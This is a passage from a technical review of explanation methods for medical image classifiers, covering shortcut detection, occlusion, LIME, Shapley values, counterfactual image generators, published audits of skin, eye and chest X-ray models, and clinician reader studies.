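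Whole-image displays have revealed this kind of shortcut too. The network in *Attri-Net* (2024) has a typical map of the whole image for each disease. After researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays with enlarged hearts, the text was clearly legible in the map for that condition and faintly visible in the map for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart.

### Why prototypes are likely to miss diffuse shortcuts

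A local shortcut, such as a colour chart or a text marker, occupies a particular area, so a patch can show it. A diffuse shortcut is spread over the image, as with a scanner's noise pattern, the overall brightness, or subtle differences in tissue that indicate a patient's age, sex or race. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists image resolution, demographic attributes and hospital markers as features that medical models may rely on.

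A diffuse cue can affect every cell of the feature map, and therefore every prototype. Suppose a network has 20 fracture prototypes, each with a weight of 5, and one scanner's noise raises every presence score by 0.03. Each prototype then adds only 0.15 points to the fracture score, but together they add 3. Every displayed patch would still show bone, and switching off any single prototype would remove only a twentieth of the effect, so the person checking the prototypes would have no obvious one to remove.

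A network might also learn a separate prototype for the noise. The display would show it as a noisy patch of tissue next to another noisy patch, and a doctor would probably compare the tissue rather than the noise. Training may prevent some of this. PIP-Net learns to assign altered versions of an image to the same prototypes, which should make it less sensitive to changes in colour or brightness. This should only work for the kinds of change that its developers included.

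Patient attributes can also be hard to recognise even when they are visible in a specific part of the image. For example, an arthritic hip joint looks like a reasonable thing for a fracture network to match, so a reader who sees that patch has no particular reason to think of the patient's age.

### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted or measured a diffuse shortcut in medical images and compared prototype or nearest-example explanations on it. The closest experiment with prototypes is still that of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which JPEG compression indicated the bird species and the displayed patches did not reveal this shortcut. Recent work does show that diffuse shortcuts are common, are hard to remove, and affect nearest examples.

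Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two kinds of shortcut directly but did not test explanations. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and added either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. For the results in the table, the added feature agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table shows the difference in the share of sick patients detected between test images where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and those where it pointed to the wrong one, so 0 is ideal.

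| Training method | Noise everywhere | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Boland and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with part of another, greatly reduced reliance on the squares but did not reduce reliance on the noise. Boland and colleagues use a second network, trained on a small set of clean images, to guide the main one at every layer. This reduced reliance on both, and on skin photographs it removed nearly all reliance on the noise. They also found that the noise made the network overconfident from its earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones. Prototype models compare prototypes with vectors from the final layers, so the noise may already have influenced all of those vectors.

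Real shortcuts are harder to map than planted ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that the regions linked to shortcuts in a chest X-ray collection were spread over much of the image. The paper reports this tentatively, partly because the signs of the disease, fluid around the lung, also vary in position.

In brain MRI, several whole-image features can reveal the hospital, including the outline of the head and the brightness histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness and contains no locations. No patch prototype could display either one. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) trained small classifiers to name the site where a scan was made. Their balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 1.00 from the images, 0.73 to 0.86 from the outline of the head alone, and 0.22 from age, sex and diagnosis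 combined. After one program for removing site differences had processed the scans, a classifier could still identify the site from the brightness histogram with a balanced accuracy of 0.71. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site could be identified even from a degraded version of the scan.

### Nearest examples that share a hospital

The best evidence on nearest examples comes from microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently, which changes the colours throughout an image. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took 2,000 small images of five cancers from five medical centres and found each image's 50 nearest neighbours in the embeddings of ten foundation models. They divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only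 Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The five cancers came from five different organs, so there were clear biological differences between them.

de Jong and colleagues also let the neighbours vote on the cancer type and examined the mistakes. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer came from the same centre as the new image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. A pathologist would have seen similar-looking tissue with the wrong diagnosis. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a larger benchmark of this kind, with 34 medical centres, to test ten models.

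Whole examples have one advantage over patches here, because archives often record the hospital, scanner, and patient's age and sex. If a display listed these beside each neighbour, a doctor could notice that all five neighbours came from the same hospital, even if this was not visible in the images. This works only for attributes that someone recorded and listed.

The fact that neighbours share an attribute also does not prove that a classifier uses it, unless the neighbours vote on the label, as in de Jong and colleagues' test. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore measures separately how easily the scanner can be identified from a model's embedding and how well the model works on a new scanner.

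Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested influence functions on networks they had deliberately trained to use a shortcut. In X-rays of hands and knees, the shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. When the new image contained the shortcut, more of the most influential training images did too. This held even for the blur, which the heatmaps they tested could not reliably reveal. When the new image did not contain the shortcut, the influential images looked much like those of a network that did not use it. A developer therefore has to suspect the shortcut already to choose the right image to examine.

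Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. When the explanation consisted of influential training images, the median rating was 3 out of 5 for both the sound network and the faulty one. Telling participants about possible shortcuts beforehand did not change either rating.

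## Perturbation and counterfactual images

A prototype or a nearest example leaves the viewer to guess which shared feature affected the label. Changing the image and running the classifier again can test that guess. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Researchers have used them to check whether displayed prototype matches were real. Counterfactual methods redraw the image until the classifier gives a different answer. Both kinds of method work on ordinary classifiers.

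### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. Software covers a square of the image with grey or black, runs the classifier on the result and subtracts the new score from the original. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.90 for the uncovered image and 0.35 with one square covered, that square gets a value of 0.55. The software repeats this at every position and displays the values as a heatmap.

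Occlusion tests each region while the rest of the image stays visible, so it misses evidence that appears twice. In diabetic eye disease, abnormal small vessels in one quadrant of the retina are enough for the severe grade. Suppose a patient has them in two quadrants and the classifier applies the rule correctly. Covering either one leaves the other visible, so the grade stays severe. Occlusion therefore gives both quadrants a value of 0, although the grade depends entirely on them.

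### Hiding regions in combination

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several regions at once:

1. The software divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes several hundred copies, each with a random selection of regions hidden.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

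The number the formula assigns to a region is that region's importance.

Shapley values, which Wolf and colleagues used to map ProtoPNet's matches on chest X-rays, average a region's effect over every possible combination of the others. For region i out of n regions, the value is:

φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the classifier's score when only the regions in S are visible, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The last bracket is the change in score when region i is added to S. The fraction before it is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random ordering of all the regions. The values of all the regions add up to the score for the full image minus the score with everything hidden.

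In the example, the score is 1 if the grade is severe and 0 otherwise. Region A can join either the empty group or the group containing B, and each has a weight of 1/2. Joining the empty group raises the score from 0 to 1, and joining B leaves it at 1. A's value is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, and B's is the same.

Shapley values are split between both regions, but they are the same for this patient as for one whose label needs both regions together. The table compares the two cases. The last row uses weights of 1 for the full image, 0.5 for each copy with one region hidden, and 0.1 for the copy with both hidden.

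| Method | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| LIME, copies near the original weighted more | 0.2 each | 0.8 each |

The difference matters to a doctor who doubts one of the two findings, because the diagnosis still holds if either finding is enough but not if both are needed. A display could make this clear by adding the score for each region shown alone.

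Shapley values can also spread the evidence thinly. If a retina has twenty identical spots and the classifier uses only the best match, each spot gets 0.05 of the credit. The heatmap then looks faint everywhere, even though one spot would have been enough to produce the same score.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use ReX, a program that searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is covered. In the retina with two affected quadrants, either A or B alone would be such a set. ReX can also search for a "complete" explanation, which must keep the label when shown alone and change it when hidden. In this retina, only A and B together meet both conditions.

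Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on classifiers for brain MRI scans and skin photographs. ReX can find several separate sets of pixels in one image that are each sufficient for the classification, but they report that none of their images had more than one. Multiple sufficient sets may be rare when an image shows a single tumour or lesion. They should be more common in images with many lesions, such as retinal images, which the study did not test.

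### What to put in the gap, and how long it takes

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. ReX typically uses zero, which is black in most images. On a chest X-ray, air appears black. Covering fluid around the lung with black could therefore lower the score for fluid and raise the score for a collapsed lung, which leaves air in the same space. On a skin photograph, a black square could look like dark pigment.

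Blurring the region avoids hard edges but leaves the colour and rough size of a large lesion. Filling it with generated healthy tissue looks more natural, but the result then also depends on the model that generated the tissue. These problems are worse with LIME and Shapley values, which hide many regions at once. On average, the groups of regions in the Shapley formula leave about half the image hidden.

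The number of classifier runs limits how finely these methods can divide an image. A 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, so occlusion takes 729 runs. Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of regions, or about a million runs for 20 regions. That takes about half an hour at 570 images per second, the speed Brendel and Bethge measured for ResNet-50. For 196 regions, the number of combinations has 60 digits, so software estimates the values from random orders of the regions. A hundred orders of 196 regions take about 19,600 runs, or 34 seconds, and the result varies somewhat from one sample to the next.

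According to Kelly and colleagues, masking is also less suitable for explaining why a classifier found no tumour, because hiding parts of a healthy brain scan normally leaves it healthy. It is more useful to ask what would have made the classifier find one.

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence lies. *GANterfactual*, which presents a method for generating counterfactual X-rays and tests it with 118 people, points out that users still have to work out why a region mattered, especially when the difference lies in texture. Covering a whole heart removes its size, outline and brightness together, so a drop in the score does not show how much was due to size.

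### What a counterfactual image has to satisfy

Software that produces a counterfactual image tries to make three quantities small at once:

total = prediction error + a × distance from the original + b × lack of realism

The prediction error is small when the classifier gives the altered image the target label. The distance term keeps the altered image close to the original, so that it still shows the same patient. The third term penalises images that do not look like real scans. The developers' choice of a and b affects what the viewer sees.

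The software can redraw most of the image when a is small, and it may find a change too faint for a person to see when a is large. Such faint changes can work because many classifiers are sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people. Without the realism term, adding these patterns is often the easiest way to change the label.

Most methods use a generative model to keep the images realistic. The first medical ones used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) trained a generator to exaggerate a disease step by step, producing a series of images with rising scores. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) used StyleGAN, a type of GAN with separate controls for different visual features, on chest X-rays. Researchers still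 develop GANs for this purpose. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes one for tuberculosis and brain tumours that explains a label by the difference between the original image and its counterfactual.

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) trained one on retinal photographs with 1,000 noise steps. To make a counterfactual, they add noise to a patient's photograph up to the halfway point and then remove it step by step. At each step, they use the classifier to steer the image towards the target label and a penalty to keep it close to the original photograph. One counterfactual takes about 1.14 minutes.

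When an ordinary classifier guided the changes to images of healthy retinas, the resulting lesions were hardly visible. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, which produced clear lesions but was less accurate. They combined the two by keeping the direction of the second classifier's guidance within a limited angle of the first's. The finished image thus partly reflects a classifier other than the one it explains.

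To test realism, they showed ten people (six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers) two real photographs and one generated photograph at a time. Participants picked out the generated one in 36.3% of trials, close to the 33% expected by chance. With an older method that used no generative model, ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time. Generated OCT scans were spotted more often than expected by chance.

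In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes had diabetic disease serious enough for referral. They judged 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones correctly. The test used generated photographs that more than five participants had mistaken for real, so the result applies to the method's more convincing images.

Flow matching, a newer technique, learns a smooth path between noise and images that software can follow in both directions. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a program called RadCF. The program follows the path from a patient's X-ray back to noise, using the patient's actual age, sex, camera view and fluid status. It then changes one of these attributes and follows the path forward to a new image. The user chooses which attribute to change and then checks whether the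 classifier's label changes, whereas the other methods search for a change that alters the label.

### Two dermatologists and five skin classifiers

The most detailed medical audit by counterfactual images is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023). They examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it:

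- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier;
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe;
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps;
- a smaller version of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection held 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin scope, and the other held 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

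The generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. DeGrave and colleagues compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, so any side effect that the generator adds to every image appears in both and cancels out.

They also corrected a flaw in the method by Singla and colleagues, whose discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had similar scores. This could teach the generator to copy any feature common in those images, even one that did not affect the classifier. The new discriminator compared generated images with all real images, so training rewarded a change only if it moved the classifier's score.

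DeGrave and colleagues also had to lower the weight on resemblance from 100 to 3 before they could see the differences. Invisible changes that alter a label were therefore unlikely to appear in the audit.

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible artefacts. The researchers kept 100 dermoscopic images and the 92 clinical photographs that passed the checks for all five classifiers, which made 960 pairs. The dermatologists then judged the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw, at first in their own words and later partly by choosing from a list compiled from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so the whole set would take one person about 24 hours.

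| Feature that differed | Direction of the effect | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant for DeepDerm and both apps | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, mainly for the competition classifier | Accepted sign |
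| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | May reflect the part of the body |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May reflect age, sun exposure or the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Lighting or colour balance |
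| Darker surrounding skin, clinical images | Malignant | Skin tone, lighting or camera settings |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference and appeared in most pairs. All five classifiers therefore relied partly on a sign that dermatologists use, but they also responded to features outside the lesion. In the competition classifier's dermoscopic pairs, the dermatologists noted a difference in background pinkness in up to 42% of cases.

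DeGrave and colleagues checked the pinkness result without a generator by shifting the colours of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images with a formula and rerunning the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because the edit changed only colour. They found no reliable way to edit most other features individually, such as the pigment network, so the findings on those features depend on the generated images.

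The counterfactuals also explained some mistakes. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign, and the counterfactual it classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair. The dark pigment that would worry a dermatologist had counted towards the benign label. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

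How often a difference appears does not measure how strongly it affects the score. A faint change in colour might shift the score a lot and still escape notice, and hair can only change in images that contain skin where hair could grow. The two dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe. Only 92 of the 889 clinical photographs passed the checks, so the audit may also miss what happens in photographs the generators handled badly.

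### Google's audit of eye photographs and chest X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied a StyleGAN-based method called StylEx to eight classifiers. The audit, which Google funded, has four stages:

1. Train a classifier for the task, or take an existing one, and check that it performs well on new images.
2. Train a generator on the same images to reproduce each one so closely that the classifier gives the copy the same score.
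3. Turn each of the generator's controls up and down, one at a time, and keep the ones that change the classifier's score by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images.
4. Show experts the altered images, and have them describe what changed and suggest why it is linked to the label.

The second stage makes the generator reproduce whatever features the classifier relies on, even subtle ones that an ordinary generator might leave out. The third stage shows the experts one feature change at a time. The panel's medical members were one ophthalmologist and one chest radiologist, who discussed the images with engineers and social scientists.

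| Image and task | Area under the curve | Feature that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photograph, cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Eye photograph, low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Fainter vessels on the eye | Known sign |
| | | Thicker eyeliner | Probably reflects sex and age |
| Eye photograph, poor blood sugar control | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign, related to eyelid glands |
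| Retinal photograph, smoking | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retinal photograph, high blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retinal photograph, male sex | 0.939 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Chest X-ray, abnormal | 0.969 | Larger left ventricle, wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
| | | Different exposure | Probably reflects how and where staff took the film |
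| Chest X-ray, Black race | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| | | Lower collarbones | Probably reflects the camera view |

The cataract and left ventricle results were checks on the method, since doctors already know these signs. The eyeliner result exposed a shortcut. Women have low haemoglobin more often than men, and the classifier probably used eyeliner as a sign of sex. Eyeliner also raised the score of a classifier that predicted female sex.

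The collarbone result is harder to interpret. Collarbones usually appear higher on films taken at the bedside, and the panel expected more of these films among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates. But the classifier linked higher collarbones with a lower probability of Black race. In Google's summary of the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that the racial mix of the training data differed between the two views in a direction consistent with the classifier's association.

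The exposure finding is less certain. Lang and colleagues say in one passage that darker, over-exposed films raise the score for "abnormal", and in others that low exposure raises it. Exposure may well affect the score, but a developer who wanted to correct the classifier would have to recheck the direction of the effect.

Several of the classifiers were also weak. Lang and colleagues aimed for an area under the curve of roughly 0.8 or more, because there is little point in explaining a classifier that has learned little. The classifiers for blood sugar, smoking and blood pressure fell clearly short. The possible new sign of poor blood sugar control comes from the weakest of the eight classifiers.

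The third stage discards controls that raise the score for some images and lower it for others, which Lang and colleagues took as a sign of unrealistic images. This step could also remove real evidence. In the rule behind Gallée and colleagues' synthetic nodules, for example, an oval shape raises the class of some nodules and lowers that of others. Lang and colleagues caution that the workflow is meant to help developers understand models and datasets, and may not explain an individual patient's result.

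### Heart size, number of lesions and overall tone

A counterfactual image can show a property of the whole image because the generator can change all of it. To raise the score for an abnormal chest film, StylEx moved the left border of the heart outwards, a change that a patch of the border alone would not show. Singla and colleagues evaluated their generated films with the cardiothoracic ratio, so they could measure the change in heart size instead of judging it by eye.

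*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) describes a related method that expresses changes to the classifier's input as written concepts instead of generating an image. A larger heart diameter and a larger cardiothoracic ratio did the most to change the classifier's output from "no finding" to "enlarged heart". The explanations can include only concepts that the developers listed.

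Edited images could also show whether a classifier uses the ratio or only the heart's width. The heart in the earlier example is 15 centimetres wide in a 28-centimetre chest, a ratio of 0.54. Narrowing the heart to 13 centimetres gives 0.46, and widening the chest to 32 centimetres gives 0.47. A classifier that uses the ratio should change its label in both cases, while one that responds only to the heart's width should change it only in the first. Neither audit ran a test like this, or one that changed one breast and kept the other the same.

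When Ilanchezian and colleagues turned images of healthy retinas into diseased ones, the generator added several kinds of lesion, and the number of lesions depended on the weight they gave to staying close to the original. With a weight of 0.7 or 0.5, a few small lesions appeared. At 0.3 there were more, and at 0.2 they were large and bright and the blood vessels had changed as well. The classifier labelled almost all versions with the three higher weights as diseased, so a doctor could not infer from any one of them how many lesions it requires.

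Counterfactuals can also change the colour, brightness or camera view of the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues think heatmaps would have missed most of the features they found, since several overlap or spread over the whole photograph. The clearest example is pinkness, for which a heatmap could at best have marked all of the skin.

Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lung, planting a shortcut by giving each one data with a stronger artificial link between fluid and camera view than the last. They then used RadCF to change only the view of each test film. This changed the classifier's label in 11% of films when there was no artificial link and in 47% when the link was strongest. Accuracy on real films barely reflected this increase, with the area under the curve staying between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers.

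Nauta and colleagues found a similar shortcut in hip X-rays only because someone recognised the view in the patches of 20 prototypes. A developer can use RadCF to test the effect of the view directly, but has to suspect it first. Classifier-guided methods such as StylEx can reveal a feature that nobody suspected.

Xing and colleagues also used the altered films to correct the classifiers. After they added films with an altered view to the training data, the label changed in 11.5% of test films even under the strongest link. The figure without correction in that comparison was 59.3%.

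### What the generator adds

Kelly and colleagues object that most counterfactual methods explain one black box with another. If a generated scan shows a new shadow, the shadow may have been needed to change the classifier's decision, or the generator may have added it because diseased scans tend to have one. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often changes the shape of an organ, which can produce anatomy that does not occur in patients. A change of shape is the right explanation for an enlarged heart, so a viewer cannot recognise this fault from the image alone.

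Running the classifier on the generated image shows that the changes together alter the label, but not that each one contributed. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem by revising the discriminator, and they found the same features when they retrained a generator from scratch. Changing one control at a time, as StylEx does, or using a formula to edit one feature of a real image gives better evidence about a particular feature.

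Kelly and colleagues propose a way to make counterfactual images without a generator. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, their program finds the most similar scan labelled diseased. ReX then extracts the pixels that were sufficient for the diseased label. The program places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of the abnormality in the other scan, and shifts the brightness inside it step by step towards the extracted values. If the label does not change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

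They compared this program with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin photographs. When it used complete explanations, the program changed the label of 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin photographs while staying close to the original. The GAN's images resembled one another far more than the original images did, so it had apparently learned one change that worked on nearly every image. Some of the diffusion model's skin images showed an entirely different lesion.

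The comparison favored small changes, which suits a method that edits a small rectangle, and both generators ran with their default settings. The GAN and the diffusion model changed the labels of more skin photographs when larger changes were acceptable. The rectangle's position comes from another patient's scan or from the user. A successful edit shows that the classifier responds to certain brightness values at that spot, but it might be more sensitive to changes elsewhere.

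The edited images need not look medically plausible. Kelly and colleagues regard this as an advantage in an audit, because a meaningless smudge that turns "healthy" into "tumour" reveals a fault. DeGrave and colleagues restricted their audit to realistic images because they wanted to know how the classifiers would behave in use. Unrealistic edits are useful for finding weaknesses, but realistic ones tell a doctor more about what influenced the label of an ordinary scan.

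### Features that change together

A generator learns from real images, in which some features usually occur together, so it may also change them together. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker background in the malignant versions was darker skin or poorer lighting. If it was skin tone, the classifier would give more malignant labels to people with darker skin. Poorer lighting could also put them at a disadvantage, because camera settings often suit light skin better.

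RadCF has the same difficulty, even though the user chooses which attribute to change. In Xing and colleagues' main evaluation, a separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of the films whose view had been changed, but it detected the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of the edits may therefore have added or removed fluid, although the separate classifier also makes mistakes. Such changes in fluid could account for part of the 11% of labels that changed without any planted shortcut.

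RadCF also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image, and Xing and colleagues concede that real data probably violate this. For example, patients with more fluid are less mobile, so they are more often lying down when X-rayed. An unrecorded illness could affect both the view and the image's appearance.

### Several valid answers

Many different changes to an image can flip its predicted label. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that the search for counterfactual images has too few constraints and can introduce irrelevant changes, particularly when the classifier's probabilities are unreliable.

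Suppose a classifier labels a 224 by 224 chest film "enlarged heart", and either of two edits would reverse the label. One removes a strip of the heart's border 8 pixels wide and 80 high, changing the brightness there by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other darkens the whole film by 0.05. The absolute changes summed over all pixels are 320 for the border edit and about 2,500 for the darkening, so the border edit is smaller. Another common measure, the square root of the summed squared changes, is 12.6 for the border edit and 11.2 for the darkening, which makes the darkening smaller.

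A doctor who saw only the winning edit would conclude that the classifier relies on heart size under one distance measure and on exposure under the other, when it relies on both. Kelly and colleagues' program always returns the same answer for the same scan, but it could return a different one with another distance measure or collection of diseased scans. Showing several counterfactuals, or one for each feature as StylEx does, shows more of the features the classifier relies on.

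### From the model to the patient

A counterfactual shows how a classifier's output depends on an image. Removing eyeliner from a photograph lowers the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, but removing it from the patient would not change their haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues emphasise that their method does not establish causes and that the features it finds are hypotheses for further research. Even the paler eyelid margin could come from medication, irritants or make-up.

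A counterfactual image is easier to mistake for a prediction when it shows a plausible future for the patient. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using their retinal images to train doctors and educate patients. For that purpose, the lesions have to match how the disease develops. Ophthalmologists judged that the generated lesions look like real ones, but the tests did not examine whether the disease would produce them in those places in that patient's eye. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanations in medical imaging, describes counterfactuals as a source of insights for personalised medicine. Supporting that claim requires evidence about patients, which an audit of a classifier cannot supply.

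### The four kinds of explanation compared

The table assumes that the patch prototypes use max pooling, as in ProtoPNet.

| Method | Question it answers | Size, count and symmetry | What it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch prototypes | Which learned patches does the image match, and how much does each match add to the score? | Can affect a match through the surrounding context, but the patch does not show this | A network that developers built and trained around prototypes | The match can depend on pixels outside the box |
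| Nearest examples | Which training images resemble this one, or influenced the prediction? | Visible to the doctor, with no sign of whether the classifier used them | An archive with reliable diagnoses and permission to show the images | The images can be alike for reasons unrelated to the label |
| Perturbation | Which regions does the score depend on? | Can test count by hiding lesions in combination, but does not isolate size or symmetry | Many runs of the classifier and a choice of fill | The score can react to the fill instead of the missing tissue |
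| Counterfactual images | What change to the image would change the answer? | Can show all three if the software can draw the change | Usually a generator trained on many similar images, and experts to name the changes | The generator can add irrelevant changes or alter several features together |

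## Studies with clinicians

Only tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them. In a reader study, researchers compare clinicians' judgments of the same kind of images with and without an aid. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies from before mid-November 2025 in which people evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. It concluded, based on 11 studies, that example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results.

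Most of the 51 studies tested heatmaps or similar maps. In the better-designed ones, heatmaps tended to raise doctors' trust without making them more accurate. For example, 35 neurosurgeons judging brain MRI scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The evidence is thin overall, because two thirds of the studies involved ten people or fewer and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

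### What counts as an example

The 11 example-based studies tested very different displays. The table sorts them by what the reader saw.

| Display | Studies | One of the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 4 | 118 people predicting a pneumonia classifier's answers |
| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 1 | 10 readers |
| Similar past cases | 1 | 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures |
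| Influential training images | 2 | 27 ophthalmologists interpreting six kinds of AI output |
| Prototypes of image parts or attributes | 2 | 6 radiologists judging lung nodules |
| Prototypes of concepts | 1 | 5 gastroenterologists |

Only one study tested similar past cases and three tested prototypes of any kind, so the favourable verdict on the whole group is weak evidence about explanations that show a matching patch. The grouping also obscures unfavourable results. The six radiologists did worse with prototypes when the AI was wrong, but Ud Din and colleagues discuss that study with the heatmap studies. The 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

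### Predicting the AI's answer

The review's strongest evidence for examples comes from the user study in *GANterfactual*, the largest of the 51. Ud Din and colleagues count its 118 participants among their total of 861 clinicians, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the participants were not experts. The participants came from an online job platform, and only eight reported any experience in health care.

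Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 chest X-rays: a generated counterfactual, the regions that LIME ranked highest, or a map made by relevance propagation. The classifier was right about six and wrong about six. Participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's answer.

People with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much better than people with relevance maps or LIME, by about one and a half standard deviations in each case. They were also more satisfied with the explanation and more often named cloudy lungs as the sign the classifier used. They trusted the classifier more than people with relevance maps did, but not significantly more than people with LIME. Ud Din and colleagues are therefore wrong to report that counterfactuals did better on every measure, including trust. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the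 counterfactual group did but predicted its answers much less accurately, so their trust was poorly founded.

The prediction task favoured counterfactuals. The generator always moves an X-ray towards the opposite label, so participants could infer the classifier's answer from the direction of the change. If the lungs became clearer, the answer must have been "pneumonia". The maps revealed less because they tended to mark similar areas of the lung for both answers. The researchers also exaggerated the changes in the counterfactuals to make them clear to lay people, and they doubt that such images would suit experts. The comparison tested how well people understood the classifier, so it did not establish that counterfactuals help anyone diagnose pneumonia.

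### Accuracy with similar cases

In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), ten specialist orthopaedists and six residents each examined 18 X-rays for fractured vertebrae. After a doctor's first answer, software displayed the two most similar past cases with the same diagnosis and the most similar case with the opposite one. The doctor then gave a final answer. The software did not offer a diagnosis, so the cases served as evidence about the patient rather than as explanations of a prediction.

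Accuracy over the 288 decisions rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The p-value was 0.53, so a difference at least this large would appear about half the time if the cases had no effect. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless call the gain significant. The doctors changed only 16 answers, improving 11 and worsening five. A test on these 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still weak evidence of an effect. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 6,000 decisions to confirm an effect this small.

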